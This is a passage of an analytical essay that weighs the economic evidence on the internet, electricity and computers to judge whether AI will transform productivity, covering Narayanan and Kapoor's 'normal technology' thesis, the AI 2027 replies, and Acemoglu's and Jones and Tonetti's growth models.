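The result about growth rates is hard to believe as a general rule. By the end of 2007 rich countries had about 20 broadband subscriptions per 100 people, so broadband should have been adding roughly two to three points of growth a year, but US productivity growth was slowing at the time. The estimate of a 2.7% to 3.9% higher level is much easier to reconcile with the national statistics, and of the estimates here it comes closest to isolating the internet's effect from that of other IT. It still covers only the first years of broadband, and it measures the gain over slower connections, not over having no internet.

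*The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) examines how undersea internet cables affected employment. The cables reached different countries' coasts at different times, around 2010, and only places near the existing land network could benefit at once. Hjort and Poulsen compared the change in employment in those places with the change in places farther from the network. The chance that a person had a job rose by 6.9% and 13.2% in two groups of countries, and by 3.1% in South Africa. They saw little sign that the connected places were simply taking jobs from the others.

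These would be very large effects, but they may not hold up. In a 2024 comment on the paper, the economist David Roodman attributed the results largely to errors in the locations assigned to survey respondents, a change of satellites in the data on night-time lights, and a definition of "connected" that was too narrow for the precision of the data. Even if the original estimates are right, they concern jobs rather than output per hour, in countries where most people previously had little or no internet access, so they don't help much in estimating the size of the internet's effect in the United States.

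### Why computers took so long to show up

In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet annual productivity growth had fallen from 2.7% before 1973 to about 1.6%. This became known as the Solow paradox.

The paradox arose partly because in 1987 there weren't yet enough computers to move a national average. It is less severe in individual industries. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the eight sectors that used computers most intensively added them at nearly 20% a year from 1973 to 1991. Before 1973, productivity grew slightly more slowly in the manufacturing sectors that later invested heavily in computers than in other manufacturing sectors, at 2.8% against 3.1%, but its growth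 jumped after they bought them.

Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) offers an explanation from the history of electric power. Electric power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply half until about 1920. A steam-powered factory had one big engine turning iron shafts along the ceilings, with belts running down to the machines. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts. That saved some fuel, but every machine still had to stand near a shaft, and the shafts kept turning when only a few machines were in use.

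The larger gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-story factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings, and an owner with a working factory had good reason to wait until it wore out. In the 1920s, once enough owners had rebuilt, annual TFP growth in manufacturing was about five percentage points higher than in the previous decade. David could account for about half of that increase with the growth in electric motors.

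This delay also depends on the starting year. From the first power stations to 1920 is nearly forty years, but from 1894, Jovanovic and Rousseau's starting date, it's 26 years, the same as from ARPANET to the productivity boom.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) uses the same idea to model errors in productivity statistics. Suppose a retailer pays its staff for 10,000 hours of work to reorganize its warehouses around a new ordering system. Statisticians count the hours as an input but don't count the reorganized warehouses as an output, even though they are an asset that may be useful for years, so measured productivity falls. Later the warehouses help produce more sales, and because nobody counted them as an investment, measured productivity rises by more than it should. On a graph, the error dips and then climbs, like a J.

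Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting the hidden investments tied to computer hardware and software would put US TFP 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004, and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. That correction is large, but it built up over decades and covers all kinds of computing, so we can't add it to the boom's 14%. It is also too small to explain the slowdown. Between 2004 and 2017 the gap widened by about 4%, or 0.3 points a year, whereas annual growth in output per hour had fallen by 1.5 points.

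Industry data for 1987 to 2004 provide more direct evidence of a delay. In *Information and Communications Technology as a General Purpose Technology*, Basu and Fernald found that industries that built up more IT in the 1990s tended to have larger accelerations in TFP in the 2000s. After accounting for that earlier investment, industries that increased their use of IT in the 2000s did worse in those years, as you would expect if they were reorganizing. Oliner and colleagues also found some support for the J-curve, because including hidden investment in their accounts made the late 1990s look better and the years after 2000 look worse. However, their industry data linked IT capital to productivity changes only in the 1990s, so the case for delayed gains after 2000 isn't settled.

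### Electricity, plumbing and free services

Robert Gordon, who doubted in 2000 that IT was as important as electricity, made the full case in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He thinks late-19th-century inventions such as electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water changed almost every part of daily life, whereas computers and the internet mainly changed entertainment, communication and office work. He puts US TFP growth at 1.89% a year for 1920–70, 0.57% for 1970–94, 1.03% for 1994–2004 and 0.40% for 2004–14.

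If we take 1970–94 as the normal rate, the older inventions added 1.3 points a year for fifty years, enough to nearly double output. The internet boom added half a point a year for ten years, or about 5%. This comparison is unfair to the internet because it sets one technology against a whole group, and because the normal rate already includes some gains from computers. But David's result suggests that electricity alone would still compare well. If factory motors account for half of a five-point acceleration, then over ten years they raised manufacturing output by about 28%. If manufacturing was roughly a quarter of the economy, that added about 7% to total output in a decade, close to the figure for all of IT from 1995 to 2006. This estimate excludes electric light, refrigerators and all other uses of electricity outside the factory.

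The usual reply to Gordon is that GDP misses free services such as Google's search engine and Wikipedia. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers tried to estimate how much such services are worth to their users. They asked each person in a large online sample whether they would give up a certain service for a year in return for a stated sum. They varied the sum at random and built a demand curve from the share of people who accepted each amount. In 2017 the median American wanted $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for online maps.

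Those three sums add up to nearly $30,000, about half of US GDP per person at the time. There are good reasons not to take them at face value, which would make the internet several times bigger than the ceiling from the productivity boom. The questions about search, email and maps were hypothetical, and adding the answers counts some things twice, since someone who had lost email would value other ways of sending messages more. People can also ask for more than they could pay. When the researchers made real offers to some Facebook users, the median price for giving it up for a month was $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. Those offers carry more weight because people had to stay off Facebook to get the money.

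The bigger problem is that the same experiment can be run on older inventions. In a 2012 paper, Gordon asked readers to choose between keeping everything invented up to 2002, including laptops, Amazon, running water and indoor toilets, and having everything invented since, including Facebook and the iPad, but giving up the plumbing. He expected nearly everyone to keep the plumbing. This shows that a high price for giving something up isn't special to the internet, and GDP misses much of the value of plumbing too. It doesn't show that the internet as a whole matters less than plumbing, because the first option includes the internet of 2002.

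Free services also don't explain why growth slowed after 2004. Syverson calculated that GDP in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher, or $9,200 per person, if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace. He examined several estimates of what internet users gained beyond what they paid, and none came near that amount, according to the American Economic Association's summary of his work. Not all of the $17,530 for search engines can count toward the gap, because people already had Google in 2004. Only the increase in value since then could make up for missing growth.

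*Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) likewise found little evidence that worsening measurement explained the slowdown. The statistics already understated improvements in computer hardware before 2004, when the United States made more of that hardware itself, so the error distorted its productivity figures more then than later.

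Facebook gives a rough idea of how much free services could add to growth. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated in *GDP-B* (2019) that counting Facebook's value to users would raise annual US growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points. Ten free services of the same value, with no overlap, would add 0.5 to 1.1 points a year, compared with the 1.2 to 1.5 points that the productivity boom added. Few services are used as much as Facebook, and overlap is likely, so the true total is probably lower. But it's large enough that measuring the internet's effect by output alone would leave out benefits people care about.

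### A range for "internet-sized"

An internet-sized technology raises measured output per hour to about 3% to 14% above what it would otherwise have been. The low end comes from the study of broadband in rich countries, and the high end is the gain if the internet caused the whole productivity boom. The figure for all of IT, 8%, is a reasonable middle value because, as an estimate for the internet, it probably includes too much of the gain from cheaper computers and too little of the gain from reorganizing firms. Spread over ten years, the range is about 0.3 to 1.3 extra percentage points of growth a year, with 0.8 in the middle.

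The measured gains began about four years after the web opened to the public and ended after about thirteen. Counted from the first working network, they began after 26 years and ended after 35. Value to users should be counted separately from the effect on output. It may be as large or larger, but the estimates are too uncertain to add the two together. Comparing AI with the internet on this measure would mean asking people how much they would want to be paid to give up each one.

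The total gain matters more than the annual rate. A technology that raised annual growth in output per hour by 0.8 percentage points for ten years would be comparable to the internet. One that did so for fifty years would raise output per hour by about half, but nobody could tell the two apart in the first decade.

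## The argument from past technologies, and the replies

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. The title misleads some readers, because the two count electricity and the internet as normal technologies but also call them transformative. In a follow-up that September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they said that only people in the Silicon Valley bubble could mistake this view for a skeptical one.

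Their disagreement with people who expect AGI soon is therefore mostly about speed. Their comparison with electricity and the internet puts the size of AI's impact at level 8 for as far ahead as they are willing to look, but they don't claim that progress will stop there. They liken their position to someone's at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but couldn't have predicted computers.

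### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Then people and firms adopt the products, and finally the technology diffuses through society, which may require new business models, laws and habits. Narayanan used software as an example in slides he presented at a World Bank conference. The language model comes first, then a code editor built on it, then individuals making simple apps, and finally firms writing a separate program for each customer.

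A better model does little for the economy until the later stages catch up. That is why Narayanan and Kapoor told readers who were disappointed by GPT-5 in 2025 not to accept their argument because of that release, or reject it if a breakthrough came the next day.

Kokotajlo accepts the four stages. When he debated Narayanan on Bankless' podcast *LIMITLESS* (2025), both expected 2027 to look much like 2025. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI first speeds up research inside the AI companies, and the rest of the economy hardly changes until the companies have superintelligence. Kokotajlo expects delays after that too, but thinks an army of superintelligent systems would get through them in about a year, where others might expect twenty.

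So the four stages don't by themselves imply that AI's impact will take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor call the causal chain from capability to impact the core of their thesis, and they admit that many readers find it almost tautological. Even if it is, the claim that the chain takes decades needs separate evidence about each delay.

### Caution, and the people who ignore it

Safety concerns are one cause of delay. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods are harder to test. For example, a tool from the medical records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor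 had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data contained part of the answer.

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones would set the pace of adoption. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the tool to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can simply type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask whether she has missed anything. General-purpose chatbots run on devices and networks people already use, so individuals can use them without waiting for an institution to adopt them, and sometimes against its rules.

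The two sides cite very different figures for how many doctors consult chatbots. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The surveys probably asked different questions of different doctors. Even if the higher figure is right, doctors could still be making every final decision themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to change slowly.

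The software engineer Steve Newman suggests in *Lab vs. Life* (2025), an analysis of the essay, that competition might override firms' caution. Startups or lightly regulated countries could adopt AI early and out-compete everyone who follows the rules, much as Uber ignored taxi laws. Narayanan and Kapoor offer self-driving cars as a counterexample. Waymo was the most careful company and did best, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its notoriously lax self-driving unit. This is good evidence for industries where regulators can revoke licenses and the public can see accidents.

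Caution in places like hospitals and courts is much weaker evidence about the actors in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project says that AI companies, the government and the military matter most in its scenario. AI companies face little regulation of how they use AI in their own research, and they are unusually good at using it. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. In much of the argument over caution, therefore, one side is describing hospitals and courts while the other is describing laboratories and defense ministries, and both could be right.

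Kokotajlo also expects the United States and China to cut regulations for fear of losing to each other. His model is the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making planes. He reasons that the best people in a field often work several times faster than ordinary professionals, and that a superintelligence would be faster still. Converting factories might therefore take a fifth to a third of the time it took in the war. The American war effort lasted under four years, so the conversion would take roughly nine to fifteen months. But in wartime the government could order what it wanted and pay for it, and the factories and trained workers already existed. The estimate therefore shows how fast a determined state might move, and an economy of private customers would move at a different speed.

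Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is partly a recommendation. They write that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow rapid experiments on people for the sake of AI development. Newman summarizes their essay as a prediction that there is no fast path to AI so general and capable that it departs from the pattern of past technologies, and a choice by people to remain cautious. A forecaster has to treat that choice as uncertain, even if the advice is sensible. The AI Futures team has since published its own recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Economic growth is extremely fast even under this deliberate slowdown.

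Kapoor and Narayanan say that their arguments about jobs and about misuse are separate in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 post in their newsletter. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had discussed their essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, he accepted their view of jobs but not their view of the risks from cyberattacks and biology. An attacker can do damage without waiting for a firm to reorganize, so slow diffusion does not protect against misuse. Their case on misuse rests instead on how well defenders can prepare. AI could therefore have a level 9 effect on security while its effect on productivity is still at level 8.

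### Learning from use

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better driving brought in more data to learn from, but this took over two decades because the cars had to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work resembles driving more than chess. Firms don't write down much of what their employees know, and new knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people.

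*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Narayanan and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, discusses two sources of delay. Developers have to wait for data, and people may not want to be test subjects while a system still has bugs.

The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, sometimes with only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Self-driving cars took two decades because the software needed far more data than a person does, and the group sees no reason to assume that future AI will stay that inefficient. The reply is strong for driving, although a teenager also has sixteen years of experience with the physical world. It is weaker for a drug whose side effects appear after five years. An AI that learned more efficiently could design a better trial and learn more from each patient, but it would still have to wait five years to see those side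 effects.

### Exams and jobs

OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is very little evidence that it could practice law. The exam tests recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, but much of a lawyer's work is making strategic judgments on which reasonable lawyers disagree. They think that, in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work. The same problem affects forecasts. In 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

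In a November 2025 joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the AI 2027 team agrees that there is a gap between test scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do. The team gives particular weight to tests of AI research tasks, since in its scenario AI doesn't need to be good at law before it speeds up its own development. All the signatories thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI could match or beat expert humans on nearly all the leading benchmarks of late 2025, so record scores alone can't settle which side is right.

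Narayanan and Kapoor now support a different kind of test, the open-world evaluation, in which an AI system attempts one long, realistic task and researchers examine everything it did. When Google announced in May 2026 that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $916, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors pointed out that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and that Google hadn't released the code, so nobody could check how much of it the agents had copied. But they also counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck. Their 2025 essay called the gap between capability and reliability a major barrier to useful agents. They haven't withdrawn that claim, but the newer evidence counts against one part of it.

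### Is AI spreading unusually fast?

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and a popular chart compares this with the much slower growth of Facebook, Netflix and other services. Narayanan and Kapoor call the chart misleading because a social network is useless until your friends join, and Netflix started with a limited catalog and a subscription fee. Two months is also too short for anyone to have changed how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure how much people use AI and for what. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

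The AI Futures Project objects that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. People spend a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in a single session. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that AI's effect was large, because most sessions can matter very little even if a single one matters a great deal.

Narayanan and Kapoor used to think AI feels so fast because of a cognitive bias that makes any change you are living through seem bigger than the ones you have already absorbed. They now think there is a real difference. In the 1990s people heard about the internet, waited for computer prices to fall, tried it at work, and went online gradually as the number of websites grew. A new AI feature reaches everybody the same day, so people have to decide at once whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think removing the wait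 for access made diffusion only slightly faster, because learning and reorganizing take as long as before.

Their opponents think AI could shorten that part too. Earlier technologies forced firms to rearrange work around the machine, as factory owners did with electric motors, but Newman suggests that a flexible enough AI might adapt itself to the job. An accounting firm, for example, might give an AI system its manuals and let it ask colleagues questions, as it would with a new employee. The firm would then need much less new software and retraining than it did for its first computers. But the partners would still have to decide whether to trust the AI with a client's money and who is liable for its mistakes, even if the AI drafted the liability policy.

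*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, treats the speed of diffusion as one of three main disagreements behind AI forecasts. (Language models wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised.) The researchers found mixed evidence: uptake was unusually quick, results on individual tasks varied widely, and national statistics showed little effect. They doubt that more data of this kind will settle the matter, because both sides expect a lag before productivity rises. Those who think diffusion is slow expect a long lag, and those who think more capable systems will overcome the barriers don't expect current systems to have done so.

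### Equipping workers or replacing them

Electricity gave factory workers better tools. Many people think AI would be a different kind of technology if it could do everything a worker does. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that automation has always changed which work is worth paying people for. Once a machine does a task, the task becomes cheap and people move on to work that machines can't do. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control, much like today's factory jobs, many of which consist of monitoring machines.

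Machines already do far more of the world's physical work than people do, so they have replaced human labor on a vast scale before. People moved into work that needed more thought. That precedent supports Narayanan and Kapoor only if there is still other work for people to move into.

The joint statement defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper, including learning new tasks. If such a system takes over your job and you retrain for another, it can learn that job too. The signatories agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI deployed within the next decade would not be. They disagree about whether strong AGI is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory by making language models bigger, because it would need long experience in the real world. They expect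 humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also think AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, which is more than most people would expect from a "normal" technology.

In the podcast debate, Narayanan argued that most tasks are like writing, where more computing power doesn't help much. He said that people disagree about what good writing is, and that there is a limit to how persuasive any text can be. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligent AI only has to be slightly better than the best humans at every important task, so it doesn't have to be vastly better at writing. Narayanan asked why being slightly better would transform the economy, since nobody would expect a slight improvement in humans to do that.

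Kokotajlo's best answer is that number and speed count as well as quality. His scenario has a million copies of the system, each thinking perhaps 50 times as fast as a person. An economy with millions of extra top engineers would grow faster even if none of them was better than the best human engineer. How much faster depends on how often they have to wait for experiments, factories and permits. Kokotajlo himself says there are massive diminishing returns to running more copies.

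### The sectors software doesn't reach

In *Heretical Thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado asked whether AI might turn out like the internet, changing daily life without raising productivity much. People spend a large part of their income on housing, health care, energy and transportation. He thinks zoning, permits, medical regulation and the difficulty of building things hold these sectors back more than any shortage of cheap intelligence. If these sectors stay slow, even a very good digital technology adds little to the economy.

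If AI tripled output per worker in a fifth of the economy and changed nothing elsewhere, the economy could produce everything it did before with about 13% less labor. If the freed workers produced more of everything in the same proportions, total output would rise by about 15%, slightly above the top of the 3% to 14% range for an internet-sized technology. Even if that fifth of output needed no labor, the gain would be only 25%.

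Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that the parts of a job that AI speeds up are seldom the bottlenecks, because earlier technology has already sped up much of what could be sped up. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks of not upgrading it are well known. In fields such as law, AI may also help both sides equally, so lawyers could write more and better arguments without the courts settling more disputes.

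Dourado's argument is weakest in assuming that AI could transform only a fifth of the economy. If AI and robots could triple output per worker in four-fifths of the economy, total output would more than double. Health care and construction involve a lot of paperwork, diagnosis and design as well as physical labor, so AI could do part of the work without robots. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to help with the rest, including by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. That would require officials and voters to agree, and they have kept zoning rules despite many good arguments against them. Dourado's argument is strong if AI can only do work on a computer, but it gets weaker the more physical work AI can do.

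### How much history can show

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly use electricity, computers and the internet as precedents for how long AI will take. Even if we count computers and the internet separately, three cases don't support much certainty. Laplace's rule of succession says that if something has happened in all *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If three general-purpose technologies all took decades, the rule gives a four in five chance that the next one will too. Applying the rule to AI also assumes that AI is the same sort of thing as the other three, which is what the two sides are arguing about.

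The precedents also differ in how long the wait lasted. A wait that began with ChatGPT's release in 2022 would end in 2026 if it were as short as the web's, and around 2060 if it were as long as that of electric motors in factories.

We also remember these technologies because they succeeded. Newman lists the Segway, virtual reality and 3D printers among those that attracted a lot of hype and then more or less fizzled, at least so far. Anyone estimating how big AI will be should include them, which lowers the estimate. It is harder to tell how the choice of examples affects the estimated delay. Economists studied electricity and computers closely partly because the delays were puzzling, so technologies that spread without trouble may be less likely to become famous examples.

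People who expect rapid change also rely on precedents, such as wartime factories or the long record of exponential improvement in computing. Fisher and Severini criticize Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, for sometimes writing as if exponential growth were simply a property of technology. The same criticism applies to anyone who treats slow diffusion that way, because past delays had particular causes, such as the cost of rebuilding a factory or buying a home computer.

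It therefore seems better to ask which causes of past delays still apply. The cost of equipment hardly matters for a chatbot. Regulation, liability and the need for many people to agree still matter, and nobody has shown that better AI removes them. These are good reasons to expect present kinds of AI to take years or decades to have their full effect. The precedents are almost no guide to a system that could do both a worker's current job and the job they would move to next, because no such system has ever existed.

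### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor have said what would count against their thesis, though some people call it unfalsifiable. They accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed by about 2035. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, a self-reinforcing loop in which AI systems improve their own successors. In that case they expect to be wrong about nearly everything, because the parts of their view depend on one another.

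More narrowly, they predicted in the original essay that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An experiment in which a chatbot talks people into giving a bonus to charity wouldn't refute the prediction about persuasion, since people often give to charity anyway. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports secondhand that Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

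One of these commitments has a loophole. Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether a system is AGI depends on its environment as well as on the system, and that we might not know even afterwards whether somebody had built AGI. A model could then beat experts on every test without counting as evidence against their theory until firms had put it to work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to do that slowly.

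The AI 2027 team hasn't named a particular result that would change their minds, at least in the joint statement, but they have given dates. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035, each two to four years later than in April. They attributed the shift to events since then and to improvements in their model. They thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within ten years, so reaching the late 2030s without it would count heavily against their forecasts.

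Some evidence will arrive before then, but the next few years may not provide much. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both teams spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Neither side would be surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. The teams said they were working together on measurements that could distinguish their two predicted futures earlier.

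## Economic models: from less than the internet to explosive growth

Economists' estimates of AI's economic impact are very far apart. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) by well under 1% over ten years. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, simulate one economy in which growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and income becomes infinite before 2060, at which point the model no longer describes a real economy. Yet both models treat the economy as a set of tasks that people or machines perform.

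The estimates differ mostly because economists make different assumptions about what AI can do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compared five published scenarios and concluded that the results differ largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. It also noted that the low estimates consider only models of about GPT-4's generation. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree less about the pace of AI progress than about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The economic models allow for that disagreement too, since two economists can assume the same AI capabilities but disagree about how much the tasks AI can't do will limit growth in the rest of the economy.

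### Adding up the savings

Suppose a firm spends $100, of which $5 goes on tasks that AI can help with, and AI makes those tasks 14% cheaper. The firm saves 70 cents, or 0.7% of its costs. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, does this sum for the whole economy. He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting that works well when the improvements are small:

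TFP gain ≈ share of output produced by the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu puts the share of tasks at about 4.6% and the cost saving at about 14.4%. Multiplying them gives 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Earlier studies classed about a fifth of tasks as exposed to AI, and he assumes that firms will find it worth automating only 23% of those within ten years. He bases the saving on experiments in which AI cut labor costs by about 27%. The saving in total costs is smaller because labor is only a little over half of what these tasks cost.

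The internet's 3% to 14% was a gain in output per hour, which rises by more than TFP because more productive firms also buy more equipment. A common rule of thumb for converting between the two is to divide the TFP gain by labor's share of income, roughly two-thirds. That turns Acemoglu's 0.66% into 1%, a third of the lowest figure for the internet.

Suppose that AI affects tasks producing 25% of output and makes them 30% cheaper. The same formula gives 7.5%, or about 0.7 points a year, and the extra equipment brings the gain in output per hour to about 11%. Changing only the inputs moves AI's estimated effect from much smaller than the internet's to the upper part of the internet's range. The 25% is a strong assumption, though, because it exceeds the share of output from all the tasks that Acemoglu counts as exposed. AI would have to do kinds of work that those earlier studies classified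 as beyond its abilities.

In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 points a year in TFP growth, close to the figure Jones and Tonetti report. OECD economists that year estimated a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points. Goldman Sachs's economists had forecast about 1.5 points a year in 2023, but their forecast was for growth in output per worker over the ten years after firms had widely adopted AI.

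| Estimate | TFP, points a year | Output per hour, points a year (rough) | Compared with the internet (0.3 to 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.1 | Below |
| OECD economists | 0.25 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 | Within the range |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 | 1 | Within the range |
| The formula with 25% and 30% | 0.7 | 1.1 | Within the range |
| Goldman Sachs | – | 1.5 | Slightly above |

Only Acemoglu's estimate falls below internet-sized, and none in the table is close to explosive growth. The formula rules out explosive growth whatever the data, because neither the share nor the saving can exceed 100%, which limits the result to a one-time doubling of productivity. That limit is reasonable for a ten-year forecast about tools that help people write and code, but it means the low estimate isn't evidence against explosive growth from AI that can do nearly everything.

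The formula also covers only some of the ways AI could raise productivity. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins its objection with the four channels that Acemoglu himself lists. His estimate counts two of them: automation, and AI making people better at the tasks they keep. It omits better machines for tasks that firms have already automated, and entirely new tasks.

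Factory electrification shows how much an estimate like this can miss. In 1900 an economist could have calculated the fuel savings from electric motors, but no list of existing tasks and costs would have included the larger gains from rebuilding the factories. Rebuilding took decades, so the estimate might still have been about right for the first ten years. Acemoglu's estimate also covers only ten years and may be about right for the same reason, but tripling it doesn't give a thirty-year forecast.

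### When one slow task holds up the rest

Hulten's theorem stops being a good guide once some tasks become almost free. The key quantity is then the elasticity of substitution between tasks, usually written σ, which measures how readily people replace one task's output with another's when relative prices change. If σ is 0.5 and one task's output becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, people use only about 5% more of it, relatively, so they spend a smaller share of their money on it. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and any task that stays slow or costly is a bottleneck.

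With σ at exactly 0.5, the economy's output behaves like the average speed of a journey. If you spend half your travel time on a train and somebody makes the train instantaneous, you get there in half the time, so your average speed has doubled. No further improvement to the train can help. More generally, if tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs become free and nobody changes jobs, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). Jones and Tonetti give the formula for any elasticity below 1:

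new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The 2% row is Jones and Tonetti's estimate for software. If every firm and household could have all the software it wanted for free, GDP would rise by about 2%, or less at their preferred σ of 0.3. They take the 2% from the share of the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not programmers at banks and car makers. Counting those programmers would raise the gain, but even a 4% share would add only about 4% to GDP at σ = 0.5.

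The one-third row is their estimate for work that people could do remotely on a computer. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labor, and they suppose AI does half of that work with infinite productivity. At σ = 0.3, GDP rises by just under a fifth. Many people would call such an AI AGI, yet this gain is barely more than the top of the range for the internet.

Charles Jones's favorite evidence for this view is the computer. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's article by the managing editor of the journal that published it. Yet computer owners are not 100 million times more productive, and US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870. This shows that enormous progress on some tasks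 can leave the growth rate unchanged. It is weaker evidence about a technology that improves at nearly all tasks at once, since computers improved at only some.

The table's results depend on σ, especially where AI can do the most work. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Alwyn Young of about 0.4 to 0.5, but that is for substitution between capital and labor, which in their model differs from substitution between tasks. Nobody has ever seen half an economy's work become free, so economists have to extrapolate far beyond the data, using estimates from ordinary price changes. Conversable Economist also reports a figure from Jones's article, a 19% rise in GDP if AI replaced cognitive labor worth 50% of all inputs. The formula gives that figure at σ = 0.2, but at σ = 0.5 the same AI would double GDP.

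New tasks are a problem for this family of models too. When every task is essential, adding one can lower output, because it adds another possible bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti therefore keep the list of tasks fixed and count inventions as new ways of doing old ones. A farmer has always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a tractor guided by GPS. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which inventors create new kinds of goods that need new tasks, and say it made many of the same predictions. The fixed list works well for farming but is less natural for video games or genome sequencing, where it's hard to say which old task people are now doing better.

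### Where the freed workers go

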